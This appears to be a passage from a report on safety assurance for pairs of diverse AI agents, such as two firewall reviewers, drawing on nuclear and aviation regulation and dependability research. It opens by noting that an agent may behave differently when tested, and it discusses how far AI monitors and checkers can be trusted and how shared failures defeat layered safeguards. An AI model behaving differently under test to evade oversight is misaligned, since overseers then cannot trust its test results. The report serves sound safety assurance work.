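The test results also don't predict much if an agent behaves differently when it is being tested. Running more of the same tests wouldn't help, and two agents with similar training might both behave this way. Audits of ordinary work offer some protection because they examine what the agents did outside tests.

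### What nuclear and aviation regulators have said about AI

The nuclear regulators' Common Position comes closest to a rule on credit for diverse AI, and its requirements "remain applicable" to AI. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software did not update the chapters on diversity and reliability for the 2026 edition, so there is no separate allowance for AI. An operator with two diverse models would have to justify everything the models share and lower the claim accordingly.

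Most AI agents would probably fail other requirements first. For example, the task force wants engineers to be able to verify and predict how safety software runs, and to analyse code that has no unknown states. Nobody can yet do this for a large language model.

Adelard considers AI standards too immature to be a solid basis for assessing systems in use. Its companion report lists two recent documents on functional safety, ISO/IEC 5469 for AI systems in general and ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles. Adelard treats the value of diversity, how much monitors reduce risk, and how to combine several models as research questions. It places the British nuclear industry early in the first of three research phases. It expects the first AI components to be accepted in systems that need only modest reliability.

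Other nuclear projects have dealt with broader questions. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian regulators published high-level principles for using AI in the nuclear sector, which World Nuclear News' *Guidelines drawn up for AI use in nuclear sector* summarises. ONR (2026) has since reported on a seven-month trial of ways to assure AI for computer vision and data classification. An international project led by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency drafted a mock safety case for AI that monitors a nuclear plant in real time, as Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports.

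EASA has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes this as the first part of a two-stage proposal, covering AI that assists people or works with them in a team. EASA's summary sets out general aims and does not mention credit for diverse models.

### Assuring the whole system

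In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who specialize in conventional safety software, start from the principle that engineers should understand almost completely how a critical component behaves. They think this is infeasible for AI, so they recommend trusting it as little as possible and guarding it with simpler systems, some of them conventional software. They think diversity justifies only modest confidence. They consider it infeasible to validate that diverse components fail independently, and they think multiplying the components' reliabilities is too simple.

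Bloomfield and Rushby develop the practical side of this in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025). They want developers to assure the whole system in its setting, not just the model. Where only another AI can check the output, they want the checker to be diverse from the system it monitors and "demonstrably more reliable". Neither firewall reviewer would qualify as the other's checker, because each misses 2% of unsafe changes.

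*Mitigating potential deviations*, a guide to autonomous vehicles by Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, identifies the correlation between failures as the key factor in how much diversity helps. That supports measuring joint failures but doesn't settle how much credit to give for the result.

AI developers have also adopted the idea of defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) discusses Google DeepMind's approach to technical safety in this context. It gives an example in which one safety technique fails with a probability of 0.01, and a combination of techniques fails with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ if their failures are independent. Five such techniques would give that figure.

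The paper mainly examines whether such techniques share causes of failure. In its example, if one shared weakness defeated all five techniques once in 1,000 cases, the combination would fail at least ten million times as often as calculated. A developer who relies on defence in depth in a safety case therefore needs the same inventory and joint tests as the company with two reviewers. The paper argues for examining shared failures but doesn't give a rule for how much credit a developer should take.

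### Whether the old limits suit AI agents

One objection is that these limits are too lenient for AI. Regulators devised them for software that does a narrow job, such as comparing a temperature with a fixed threshold, and may run unchanged for years. An AI agent reads open-ended text, and its vendor may replace the model every few months.

The regulators' numbers are a poor fit for AI agents. The extra level allowed under IEC 61508 assumes that each element has earned its own rating, which an AI agent would struggle to do. ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ is also irrelevant to an agent that fails on 2% of demands.

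Conditions that void the claim after a change work only if the company knows about the change. Nuclear operators have faced this problem with smart sensors, because suppliers sometimes alter the software. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software requires operators to ensure that the sensors they install are the same versions that assessors examined. A company that uses a model through a vendor's online service needs a similar guarantee, or its claim could lapse without anyone noticing.

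An independence claim is even harder to support for agents that keep learning. Adelard says that a safety case for such a system would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases. Two agents that add notes to a shared memory after every task are close to being such a system. To keep the claim valid beyond the first day, their company could hold back new notes until it has reviewed them and repeated the joint tests.

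The opposite objection is that the old limits are too strict, because companies can test AI agents together quickly and count joint failures directly. At Sizewell B, enough tests to show a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would have taken one rig 160 days. If an AI review takes one minute and a company runs 1,000 copies at once, it can finish 10,000 reviews in ten minutes. The company also sees dozens of joint failures, whereas engineers testing a reactor's protection system hope to see none.

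This is a strong argument for relying on measurement instead of a list of differences between the agents. The tests may still take a lot of work, because people have to establish which changes are unsafe. At six minutes each, 10,000 changes would take 1,000 hours. More tests would also only slightly increase the reduction the company could claim for the two reviewers. With 100,000 changes and the same failure rates, it could claim a reduction of 3.1 times instead of 2.7, and no number of tests would raise the figure much above 3.3.

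The objection matters more for a pair with no joint failures in 10,000 tests, for which a company could claim a factor of 67 without the cap but only ten with it. Suppose, though, that one in 500 unsafe changes is of a kind missing from the test set, and that both agents always approve changes of that kind. The pair would then miss at least 0.2% of unsafe changes, a tenth of one agent's rate, however many tests it had passed. A company that wants to claim more than a factor of ten should therefore have to show that its tests leave out fewer than one in 500 real unsafe changes, for example by comparing the tests with a large audit of live changes.
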